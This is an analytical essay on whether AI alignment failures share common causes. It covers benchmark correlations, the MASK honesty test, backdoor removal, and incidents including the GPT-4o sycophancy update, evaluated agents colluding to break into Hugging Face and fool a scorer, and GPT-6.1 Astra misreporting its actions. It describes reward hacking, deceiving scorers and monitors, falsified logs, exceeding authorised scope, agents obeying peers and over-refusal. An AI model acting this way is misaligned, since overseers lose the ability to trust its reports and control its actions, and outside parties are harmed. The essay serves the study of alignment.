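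Refusal strictness (how readily a model refuses) was almost unrelated to truthfulness (how often it avoids false answers), with a correlation of 0.01. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlated at 0.65, so those two are distinct but substantially related. Some individual benchmarks were negatively correlated. Models that did better on AHB, one of the refusal tests, tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.56.

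The factors' names only roughly describe their contents. The truthfulness factor, for example, includes Do-Not-Answer, which tests refusal. The two benchmarks behind the contextual harm factor are the only ones scored by a program that searches for set phrases, so they may correlate partly because of how they were scored. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only the existence of at least two dimensions as robust, because their statistical criteria disagree about the third. TruthfulQA measures accuracy rather than honesty, so the correlation of 0.01 does not show whether honesty is related to refusal.

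### Why the two studies disagree

The difference between 60% and 47% is smaller than it looks, because the first figure comes from principal component analysis and the second from factor analysis. If the eight benchmarks were all equally correlated, a factor explaining 47% of the variance would correspond to a first principal component explaining about 54%. The main disagreement is about whether one dimension is enough to explain the scores.

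Over-refusal can make scores on different tests correlate negatively, but that doesn't rule out a single factor. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the refusal tests and none on OR-Bench-Hard, and OR-Bench-Hard does correlate at between −0.67 and −0.77 with two of the refusal tests. A strong negative correlation fits a single factor just as well as a strong positive one, because reversing a test's scoring changes only the sign. When the researchers fitted one dimension directly to the individual questions, two refusal tests had loadings of about 0.9 on it and OR-Bench-Hard had −0.64.

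If the tests include over-refusal, the first factor is plainly a measure of strictness, and more strictness isn't always better. A tester who left out over-refusal could mistake the factor for a measure of how good a model is. Petrova and Burden didn't score over-refusal separately. Their judge gave full marks only to answers that were both helpful and appropriate, which should have penalised needless refusal, but a trade-off within a single score can't appear as a separate dimension.

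The single factor fails in the larger study mainly because of the truthfulness tests, so the result depends heavily on which behaviours the researchers sampled. The 37 behaviours include "deception", "strategic deception" and "deception resistance", as well as "privacy" and "privacy protection". Eight of the 37 concern manipulation and only three concern robustness. If a school set five mathematics papers and one music paper, the general factor in its results would mostly be skill at mathematics. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal, which is a similar fault, but the eight also include questions of fact that a model can answer correctly without behaving well in other ways.

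The correlations may also partly reflect a *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks given for others. If a model's careful tone led the single AI judge to give it higher scores on all 37 behaviours, the correlations would rise too. Petrova and Burden found that their judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with people's on 50 conversations. Two judges from other companies mostly agreed with it on which answers were better, and it showed no favouritism towards other Claude models. None of these checks rules out a halo effect, which several judges could share. People and the AI judge also often gave similar scores while disagreeing about which faults a model had committed, which is some reason for concern. A study that used a different kind of scoring for each behaviour would help settle the matter, as the eight benchmarks partly do.

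With only 24 models, a modest second or third factor among the 37 behaviours would be hard to tell from noise. Models from the same developer are also not independent observations, because they usually share data and training methods. This affects the larger study too, where 36 of the 192 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

Both results can be true. Models that yield to pressure in one kind of conversation may well yield in others, while their answers to factual questions depend on something else. To find out, researchers would have to run both sets of tests on the same large group of models.

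### Whether the common factor is capability

A more capable model might do better on tests of good behaviour simply because it understands the tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) investigated this before most of today's models existed. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and found that one component explained about 71% of the variation in scores. They used each model's position on that component as its capability score and measured how strongly capability scores correlated with scores on safety benchmarks.

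MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks then used to measure alignment with human preferences, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. A developer could therefore raise its alignment scores by training a larger model and present the gain as progress in safety, a practice the researchers call *safetywashing*. The overlap isn't surprising, since both benchmarks score answers by whether people or AI judges prefer them, and people generally prefer competent answers. Other tests of behaviour don't necessarily have the same weakness.

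But the general factor of alignment also correlates with capability. Its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score, was 0.72. Squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, so capability statistically accounts for about half of the variation between models on the general factor. Only 19 models had both scores, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

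The strongest evidence that some good behaviour does not improve with capability comes from MASK, the honesty test that Herbster and colleagues used to measure their correction. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which is designed to separate honesty from accuracy. It starts with neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then puts the model in a situation that rewards saying something else. If a model says when asked plainly that the US poverty rate was about 11% in 2020, but then writes a press statement claiming it was below 5%, that counts as a lie.

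Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Leading models of early 2025 often lied when pressured. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 27%. When Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether it had told the truth, its answers matched the test's result 84% of the time.

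This is a dissociation across a whole group of models, although the negative correlation may exaggerate how much honesty declines. The test counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently, and larger models gave consistent answers more often. A small model with no settled view about the poverty rate can't lie about it, so the test counts it as honest even though it hasn't shown that it is.

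The result also seems to conflict with the general factor. In Petrova and Burden's data, that factor rises with capability, and most of the honesty behaviours rise with it. Perhaps developers trained their most capable models to be more honest between early 2025 and early 2026. The studies also measure different things. Computing power is only an approximate guide to ability, and MASK counts outright lies, while the other test includes flattery and omission. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same models, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

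### What happens as models grow

Comparing models from different companies mixes the effect of size with the effects of everything else those companies do. Canale avoided some of this by comparing seven untrained sizes of one family, Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. "Untrained" here means that the models had learned from text but had not yet learned to behave as assistants. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, also measured how much extra training each size needed to meet a fixed target, having published the plan and the decision rule in advance. The rule he tested was

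B = aN^α

where N is the size of the model, B is the computing power needed to correct one kind of behaviour, and a is a constant. If α is below 1, the cost of correction grows more slowly than the model. The largest model was 144 times the size of the smallest. At α = 0.48, correcting it would take about 11 times as much computing power.

| Behaviour | How often it occurred, from the smallest model to the largest | α |
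|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a view the user has stated | Rose from 61% to 96% | 0.89 (uncertain) |
| Choosing a false answer | Fell from 53% to 12% | −0.05 |
| Choosing answers that favour power, wealth or survival, or resist correction | Stayed between 37% and 48% | 0.48 |

As the models grew, one behaviour got worse, another got better and the third hardly changed, so the models didn't become better or worse aligned overall. The effort needed to correct the behaviours varied just as much, though the figure for false answers makes large models look easier to correct than they are, because they started close to the target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own error rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57. In a separate analysis of small classifiers, the effort needed to make them resist attacks grew with an exponent of 0.60.

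He also planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off, in five models of different sizes. How hard it was to remove depended mostly on whether the defender already knew the phrase. When the defender knew it, 256 training examples or fewer removed the backdoor from every model. When the defender didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five.

Training revealed a link between false and risky answers that was not apparent from comparing the seven untrained models. Among those models, the larger ones gave fewer false answers but about as many risky ones. But training the models to avoid false answers also reduced their risky answers by an average of 16 percentage points, and training them against risky answers reduced false ones by 14. Training them not to echo the user's views changed the rates of false and risky answers by 2 points or less.

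The same training thus improved two behaviours that had looked unrelated across models. The evidence is limited. Every question offered two options, so the training may partly have taught the models how to handle that format, and the transfer figures come from a single run at each size. The training against echoing also used two options and hardly transferred, which counts somewhat against the format explanation. But that training only taught a model to repeat the answer it would have given if the user had stated no view, so the model had less to learn. Even as a preliminary result, this is a reason not to use correlations between models to predict what training will do.

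### What could produce a general factor

Petrova and Burden suggest that if good behaviours go together, training one of them may improve others. They also concede that developers' similar training could explain the correlation. They can't distinguish between these possibilities because they only compared finished models.

One possible cause of such correlations is a single trait inside each model. The persona features that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o are candidates, since strengthening or weakening one of them changed behaviour on many subjects. Nobody has shown that differences in such a trait explain why some companies' models behave better than others. If they do, adjusting the trait might improve many behaviours together.

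Capability is another possible cause. A model that understands a conversation better can more easily notice that a user is leading it, step by step, towards breaking into someone's account. More capability would improve many scores, but it would hardly fix misalignment because, as Jha and colleagues warn, it might also help a badly aligned model recognise a test.

The factor may instead come from the developers, if careful laboratories work on every problem while others neglect them all. The five highest-scoring models in Petrova and Burden's ranking all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can pay for many kinds of safety work. But the two companies had different strengths. Anthropic's models averaged 4.77 on safety and 3.92 on robustness, while OpenAI's had the best robustness of any company, at 4.43, and did worst on honesty, at 3.90. With only three or four models from each company,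 these differences are only suggestive, but they are what one would expect if each problem needed its own work.

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, also credit developers' choices. They found that nine large models reasoned about equally well but differed widely in how they handled a user's false claims, scoring from 0.25 to 1.00. This is weak support because they used only 21 prompts and the AI judge was one of the models that received a perfect score.

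A general factor can appear even when no single cause affects every test. Suppose that models vary in three unrelated skills: knowing facts, standing firm under pressure and recognising harm. A test of honesty under pressure depends equally on knowing facts and standing firm, a test of resisting jailbreaks on standing firm and recognising harm, and a test of safe medical advice on knowing facts and recognising harm. Each pair of tests shares one skill, so every correlation is 0.5, and the first component explains 67% of the variation, more than the 60.2% in the study of 37 behaviours. Yet a model that learned to stand firm would improve only on the honesty and jailbreak tests, and not on medical advice. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made the same objection to Spearman's *g* in 1916, using dice in place of skills.

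Whatever its cause, the factor covers only what a judge can see in one model's answers. Like EMERGE, the 904 scenarios don't test whether people can check a system's work or whether its developer stated the right aim. Petrova and Burden did include "multi-agent coordination", which had a high loading of 0.86. But its score measures how one model acts when other agents are involved, so the two loyal agents that shared a well could both have earned full marks and still have pumped too much water.

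## Incidents: which problems failed, and whether they failed together

Several alignment failures can occur in one incident, because it can involve the people who train a model, the people who check it and the other systems it interacts with. These failures don't necessarily have a common cause. For example, a flawed reward may do harm only when oversight is too weak to catch it, so both failures would appear in the same incident even if they arose independently.

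### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to the feedback used in training. The company trains its models with several weighted reward signals, which rate answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably favoured flattery. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

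Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An example with invented numbers shows how such changes can still favor flattery when combined. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the users' signal gives them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and the users' signal for the rest, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. Two changes then each lower the main signal's share by ten percentage points. With either change alone, the candid answer still wins by 6.8 to 6.2, but with both, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.4.

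This was a failure of value specification, but only in the reward, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Nothing suggests that inner alignment failed too, since the model seems to have learned the behaviour it was rewarded for.

Much else stayed normal. OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the checks before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users had responded well.

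So oversight failed as well, and both failures involved users' approval, which was part of the reward and part of the evidence that the update was good. If people like flattery, it will distort both the reward and the evidence. This links value specification to oversight, though a developer could break the link by adding a test that doesn't depend on what users like.

Fixing either problem alone would have prevented the harm. A better reward would have produced a less flattering model, and a sycophancy test that could block a launch would have kept the flattering model from the public. But neither fix would have solved the other problem. With a better reward, for example, OpenAI would still have had no sycophancy test for its next update.

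It is harder to say whether honesty failed. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account mentions no attempt to check whether the model internally represented the ideas it praised as bad.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether an agent can use a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

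These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

They found that the agents were trying to cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. These agents had found other ways to get the flag, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject it. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and only secondarily to find answers. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the attack couldn't have improved their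 scores.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% took part.

A few agents resisted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another paused because nobody had authorised it to touch an outside company's systems. It resumed when a fellow agent, which had no authority either, posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

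OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: earning reward in unintended ways (*reward hacking*), persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces several of these to training. For example, OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but the agent obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward. This kind of cheating became more common as training went on. So did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, although its overall rate stayed about the same.

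All six problems could plausibly be part of the explanation. The last column of the table is a judgement about what would probably have happened if one problem had been fixed, since nobody has rerun the incident to test this.

| Problem | What went wrong | Would fixing it alone have prevented the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | Training sometimes rewarded cheating | Probably |
| Inner alignment | Agents tried to satisfy an imagined scorer instead of following their instructions | Probably |
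| Robustness | Some agents dropped their objections under pressure from others | Perhaps, though some needed no persuading |
| Honesty | Agents tried to make cheating look legitimate | Probably, because the main motive would have gone |
| Oversight | OpenAI's monitors didn't cover these tests, and staff missed early warnings | Probably, if staff had acted on an alert |
| Multi-agent conflict | Agents pooled their discoveries and divided up the work | Perhaps, since agents working alone would have achieved less |

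The first two rows may describe the same failure, in which case counting both would exaggerate how many things went wrong. If we define the aim as whatever was rewarded, the agents learned it well and the reward was wrong. If we define it by the instructions, which told agents to use only the intended flaw, they learned a different aim.

The agents were trying to deceive a program, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign in the reasoning they examined that agents altered their records to fool people. Honesty still mattered, because an agent unwilling to present cheating as legitimate work would have had little use for information about how to fool the scorer.

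Better oversight might also have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before it happened, but that would have helped only if someone had acted on the alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes an alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

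These agents weren't loyal like the ones on the two farms, but their interaction still made the result worse. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability would not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

Some causes also lay outside all six problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dropping these tasks from the test would have removed most of the temptation to cheat without making any agent better aligned. Unknown flaws in the software around the agents also mattered, because without them, agents with the same aims could have stayed confined.

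The models' good behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging for customers, but such dependence on the setting is also consistent with a lack of robustness.

Several of these failures might share a cause. OpenAI, quoted by CyberScoop, described the main model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". Training that rewards success and seldom rewards giving up could encourage an agent to cheat, search for forbidden tools and accept help from anyone. But OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages began with training in which it wanted agents to collaborate. Cheating and serious unauthorised messages both increased during training, but this is only weak evidence of a shared cause,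 since many behaviours become more common over the same months.

OpenAI's planned remedies are to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, train them to distrust unauthorised instructions, and train them to stay within their original permissions during long tasks. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect one remedy to be enough, although a company in a hurry might address every known problem separately even if it suspected a common cause.

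OpenAI has since reported success on one of these problems. It built a test from the incident to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in products, while the later GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the test resembles the incident OpenAI was trying not to repeat. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, so the model became better at staying in scope while one way of overseeing it became weaker. It is unclear whether one change caused the other.

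### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what people had authorised without checking with them.

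The inaccurate reports look like a failure of honesty. A model is less likely to be honestly mistaken about its own recent actions than about the outside world, because it usually has a record of them, but it can still misread that record. Exceeding its authority could be a failure of inner alignment, if the model had learned to prioritize finishing the task over following its instructions, or a failure of robustness, if it normally respected limits and ignored them only when it met an obstacle. The published descriptions fit either explanation.

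Oversight worked this time, because OpenAI tested for both faults and acted on the results, so the model was never released to the public. Of the three cases, this one shows most clearly that two problems can be separate, since people could detect dishonesty before they knew how to remove it. This applies only to faults that OpenAI thought to test for. GPT-4o had also passed its tests, because none of them measured its fault.

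Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports one improvement in the model, which was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's name for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This resembles the competition that Jha and colleagues describe, although a trade-off doesn't make the two goals incompatible.

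One speculative explanation for why honesty and respect for limits got worse together is that training rewarded the model for appearing to finish its work. A model trained this way can gain both by overstepping its permissions and by overstating what it has done. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, keep the underlying model and use further reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

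At the end of October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations. So the two behaviours got worse together in one model and improved together in another. A shared cause would produce this pattern, but so would a company training against each fault separately after both had embarrassed it.

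OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives no cause for the earlier version's faults, but it reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and cut off their internet access before resuming. That precaution limits what an agent can do outside its test, whatever its aims, but it doesn't make the agent's reports more truthful.

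### Incidents as evidence

Incidents can reveal sequences of failures that tests of single behaviours miss. At Hugging Face, impossible tasks led agents to cheat, cheating gave them a reason to deceive the scorer, and agents picked up both the methods and the willingness to use them from the message board. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for obeying restrictions, avoiding deception and unintended communication between agents. A model could pass all of these and still fail when one situation leads to the next. The card also lists tests in realistic work environments, which are more likely to catch such a sequence.

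But incidents also make problems look more connected than they are. Imagine 1,000 releases of AI models. The reward is faulty in 100 of them and, independently, the checks are poor in 200. By chance, about 20 releases will have both faults. If a faulty reward harms the public only when the checks are poor, those 20 will be the only incidents. An investigator who studied only those incidents would find that value specification and oversight had failed together every time, even though the failures were independent.

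To discover this, the investigator would need to know about the 80 faulty rewards that good checks caught, and about the releases where poor checks did no damage because there was no fault to catch. Companies have little reason to publish either. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is useful partly because the checks caught the fault and the public still heard about it.

The three cases also come from one company, whose models probably share many training methods. Each case involves behaviour that somebody noticed. Users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, but if a model had misled people more skilfully, the behaviour might never have been reported as an incident.

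The causes an inquiry identifies depend on who conducts it and what they are free to investigate. Wijk and colleagues had seven agreed questions, including one that OpenAI had requested, whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to the misbehaviour. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how effective the safeguards were. They were therefore much better able to find fault with the test than with the training reward. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they warn that it may have described the agents' actions too charitably.

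Even the reported facts can depend on who investigates. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records they examined, apparently as trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both can be true if they refer to different logs, but each alone would give readers a different view of how far honesty and oversight had failed. OpenAI also concedes that such behaviour doesn't always fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents.

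METR wants investigators to go further and check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI could then repeat such a run without the rewards for cheating. If the new agents also stopped sending unauthorised messages and trying to fool the scorer, the failures at Hugging Face would have had a common cause in training. If they stopped only cheating, OpenAI would need its separate remedies.

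## Whether "solve alignment by a deadline" is a well-posed goal

A goal is well-posed if people who disagree about almost everything else could still agree on whether it has been met. In 1966 the member states of the World Health Organization set out to eradicate smallpox within ten years. Success meant that nobody anywhere was catching the disease, and the organization accepted a country as free of smallpox only after two years of searching without finding a case. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, so it was clear that the programme had worked and that it had missed its deadline by about ten months.

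An alignment goal needs the same four parts: a named system or level of capability, a property the system should have, a standard of proof, and a date. The date can be an event, such as a company starting to train a model with a particular ability. An event is often more useful than a calendar year because the danger depends on what systems can do.

### OpenAI's four years

The best-known deadline comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use many copies of it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

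The goal had all four parts, though some were vague. OpenAI chose superintelligence as the capability level because it was a harder target than human-level AI, but gave no test for recognising it. The property was that such a system should follow human intent. Leike narrowed this in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He said the team wanted to align one system with one set of human values, and choosing those values was a separate question. He also set aside the danger that systems aligned with companies might together produce a bad future. So the goal left out part of value specification and most of multi-agent conflict.

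OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the team would also have to "convince the machine learning and safety community" of its success before the problem counted as solved. This standard is defensible. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving certain famous problems, also relies on general acceptance by experts. But the institute requires publication and a two-year wait too, and it decides for itself whether a solution has met its rules. OpenAI set no such procedure, and alignment researchers disagree about what the problem is, so some of them might be convinced while others thought the team had solved a different problem.

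Leike gave the date as mid-2027 and worked backwards from it. The team should know after two years which techniques could align the automated researcher, and should have mostly finished building it after three. But he said that the project might take longer if AI progress was slow, since the problem would then be less urgent, and that the team would have to adapt if superintelligence looked likely to arrive sooner. This flexibility was sensible, but it made the arrival of superintelligence the real deadline, and 2027 a guess about when that would be.

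Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The four years don't end until July 2027. Leike had told Filan that if the team missed its goal, it would have to tell the public, and it is unclear who would do that now.

### Conditions without a date

MIRI's call for a halt to AI development until "the alignment problem has been solved" sets a condition rather than a deadline. It doesn't specify how capable the AI systems in question are, what property they must have, or what standard of proof applies. Großmann objects that the call treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all.

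A halt on these terms might never end if every serious critic had to agree that the problem was solved. If each government or company could decide for itself, the halt would end as soon as the most impatient one claimed success. MIRI's researchers could fill in some of the missing parts. Yudkowsky's threshold, less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, is at least numerical, although nobody knows how to measure that chance.

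OpenAI set a narrower condition in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it worked to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding." This condition covers a particular training run, which is much more specific than "AI development". But "more" sets no threshold, so a single new favourable result would satisfy the condition. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

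| Goal or condition | System | Property | Standard of proof | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Superintelligence | Follows human intent | Researchers are convinced | Mid-2027 |
| MIRI's halt | None named | Alignment "solved" | None named | None needed |
| OpenAI's hold | One training run | "Alignment" | "More evidence" | None needed |

### Whether alignment can ever be finished

Some critics think that no rewording would help, because alignment isn't something anyone can finish. Some of them call talk of solving it a category mistake, as LaCroix does, but for a different reason from his. They compare alignment to peace between two countries, which people have to maintain because both countries keep changing. AI systems and the people they serve also keep changing.

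Kaarel Hänni gives the most developed version of this view in *alignment is infinite*. He describes a "big alignment problem" of making things go well as minds become better at thinking, forever. He argues that new ways of thinking will keep appearing, and that people can rarely understand one properly before it is in use. A bright person in 1900 could hardly have prepared for the internet. The axiomatic method in mathematics goes back at least to Euclid, but Kurt Gödel discovered some of the most important facts about it only two thousand years later. Hänni concludes that alignment is an endless field, like mathematics, and that it is confused to imagine a textbook from the future that solves it.

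Hänni argues that a finite method for meeting each new challenge would be like a fixed procedure for doing all of mathematics. The method itself would have to keep developing, so nobody could write it down in advance.

If Hänni is right that alignment is endless, a deadline for the big problem makes no sense. But an endless field can contain finite problems, as mathematics did with Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles published a proof of in 1995. Hänni accepts that alignment contains finite problems too, which he calls small. Two of these are creating a system smarter than humanity that is fine to create, and ending the present period of danger from AI. He thinks people could solve both, though not by the route most AI companies have in mind. He would prefer that people become smarter themselves and ban artificial general intelligence in the meantime.

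The comparison with peace also allows for a finite goal. A city never finishes supplying clean water, because pipes break and the population grows, but there can be a first day on which everyone has clean water from a utility that can keep supplying it. Similarly, a system competent at the continuing work of alignment might count as a solution, even though the work would never end. Hänni concedes in a footnote that someone could accept his argument and still hope for AI systems that handle the endless challenges for people. He expects such futures to contain almost nothing meaningfully human, but that is a prediction about the plan's outcome, and a plan with a bad outcome can still be well-posed.

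The greater difficulty is showing that a manager is competent. A water utility's record is useful evidence because its future problems will be much like the ones it has already dealt with. But if Hänni is right about new ways of thinking, an AI manager will face problems unlike any it has handled, so good performance so far would be weak evidence that it could cope.

### Whether anyone can fix the target

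Großmann makes three separate claims against solving alignment, and each affects a different part of a well-posed goal.

His first claim is that alignment is not well defined. People have to decide what a system should aim at, find out what people want, and cope with possible changes in both, which the system itself may cause. For example, if millions of people talk to chatbots every day, their views on how much independence AI should have may shift, and they will judge the chatbots partly by those views.

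He also warns against judging alignment by results. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. That would have been helpful research by the standards of the time. If transformers later caused a disaster, someone who judged only by consequences would have to call the original system misaligned. Großmann therefore recommends assessing a system against a target that people set beforehand.

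A well-posed deadline does this. His argument is a good reason not to define the property as "human values", but it doesn't rule out a narrower one. A company could require that an agent never use a password it hasn't been given, and the requirement would mean the same thing in five years, even if people had changed their minds about much else.

### What computer science rules out

Großmann's second claim is that even with a fixed target, nobody can give a general guarantee that a complex system will meet it. He relies partly on results from computer science. The strongest of these concern *undecidable* questions, which no single procedure can answer correctly for every program.

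To see how such a result works, suppose somebody had a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it would ever send a forbidden email. Take any program P that never sends email, and write a program Q that runs P and, if P finishes, sends the forbidden email. Q sends the email exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell us, for any program, whether it will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so the checker can't exist.

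The proof rules out a checker that works for every program, but people can still check particular ones. For example, Q will send the email if P just prints "hello" and stops, but not if Q runs on a machine with no network connection. A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes returning "unknown", as long as the developer refuses to use any program it can't clear. Programmers have known about Turing's result since their profession began, and they still prove that some important programs are correct, usually by writing them in a way that makes a proof possible.

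In other cases checking is possible but may take too long. Many neural networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verifying even a simple property of such a network is *NP-complete*, which in practice means that no known method always avoids a search of this kind. Yet Guy Katz and colleagues, whose 2017 paper Großmann cites for this result, also verified properties of real networks with 300 units each, which were prototypes for a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Their program could rule out most patterns in large groups.

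Language models are vastly larger than those networks, and nobody can express "is honest" as a formula for a verifier to check, so the example doesn't show that people could verify a chatbot. It does show that a worst-case result doesn't rule out verifying restricted systems. Großmann himself says this, and his argument is about a general guarantee for systems that operate in the open world.

Some researchers hope to guarantee that an AI system is safe by modeling the world mathematically and proving that the system is safe within that model, an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI. Großmann replies that the guarantee is only as good as the model. The same is true for bridges. Engineers calculate that a bridge will stand under certain loads and winds, and the calculation is useful because they specify those conditions. Anyone who sets a deadline for solving alignment should also specify the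 conditions under which systems must be aligned.

When proof is unavailable, developers have to rely on tests, and no finite number of tests can certify a system for every possible situation. They can, however, support a claim about how often it fails. If a system fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing n of them in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester therefore needs about three million tests without a failure. Even that failure rate may be too high, because, as Großmann points out, rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. A phrase like "almost always safe" is therefore too vague for a deadline unless it comes with a failure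 rate and an amount of use.

Großmann's third claim is that alignment would not be sufficient, because aligned systems can still do harm through their effects on each other and on society. This doesn't make the goal ill-posed, just as eradicating smallpox was a well-posed goal even though it was not sufficient for world health. But the claim does count against MIRI's treatment of alignment as the one thing the world should wait for. Großmann worries that people who wait for a solution that may never come will put off measures they already need.

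### A definition of solving the problem

Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, offers a definition that avoids many of these objections. It has four parts:

- *Safety*: people avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions end up dominant
- *Benefits*: people gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI
- *Creation*: somebody builds superintelligent AI agents
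- *Elicitation*: people become able to draw safely on those agents' main useful abilities

He then distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it and from handling it.

| Outcome | Has anyone built superintelligent agents? | Can people safely use their main abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | No | Does not apply |
| Handling | Yes | No |
| Solving | Yes | Yes |

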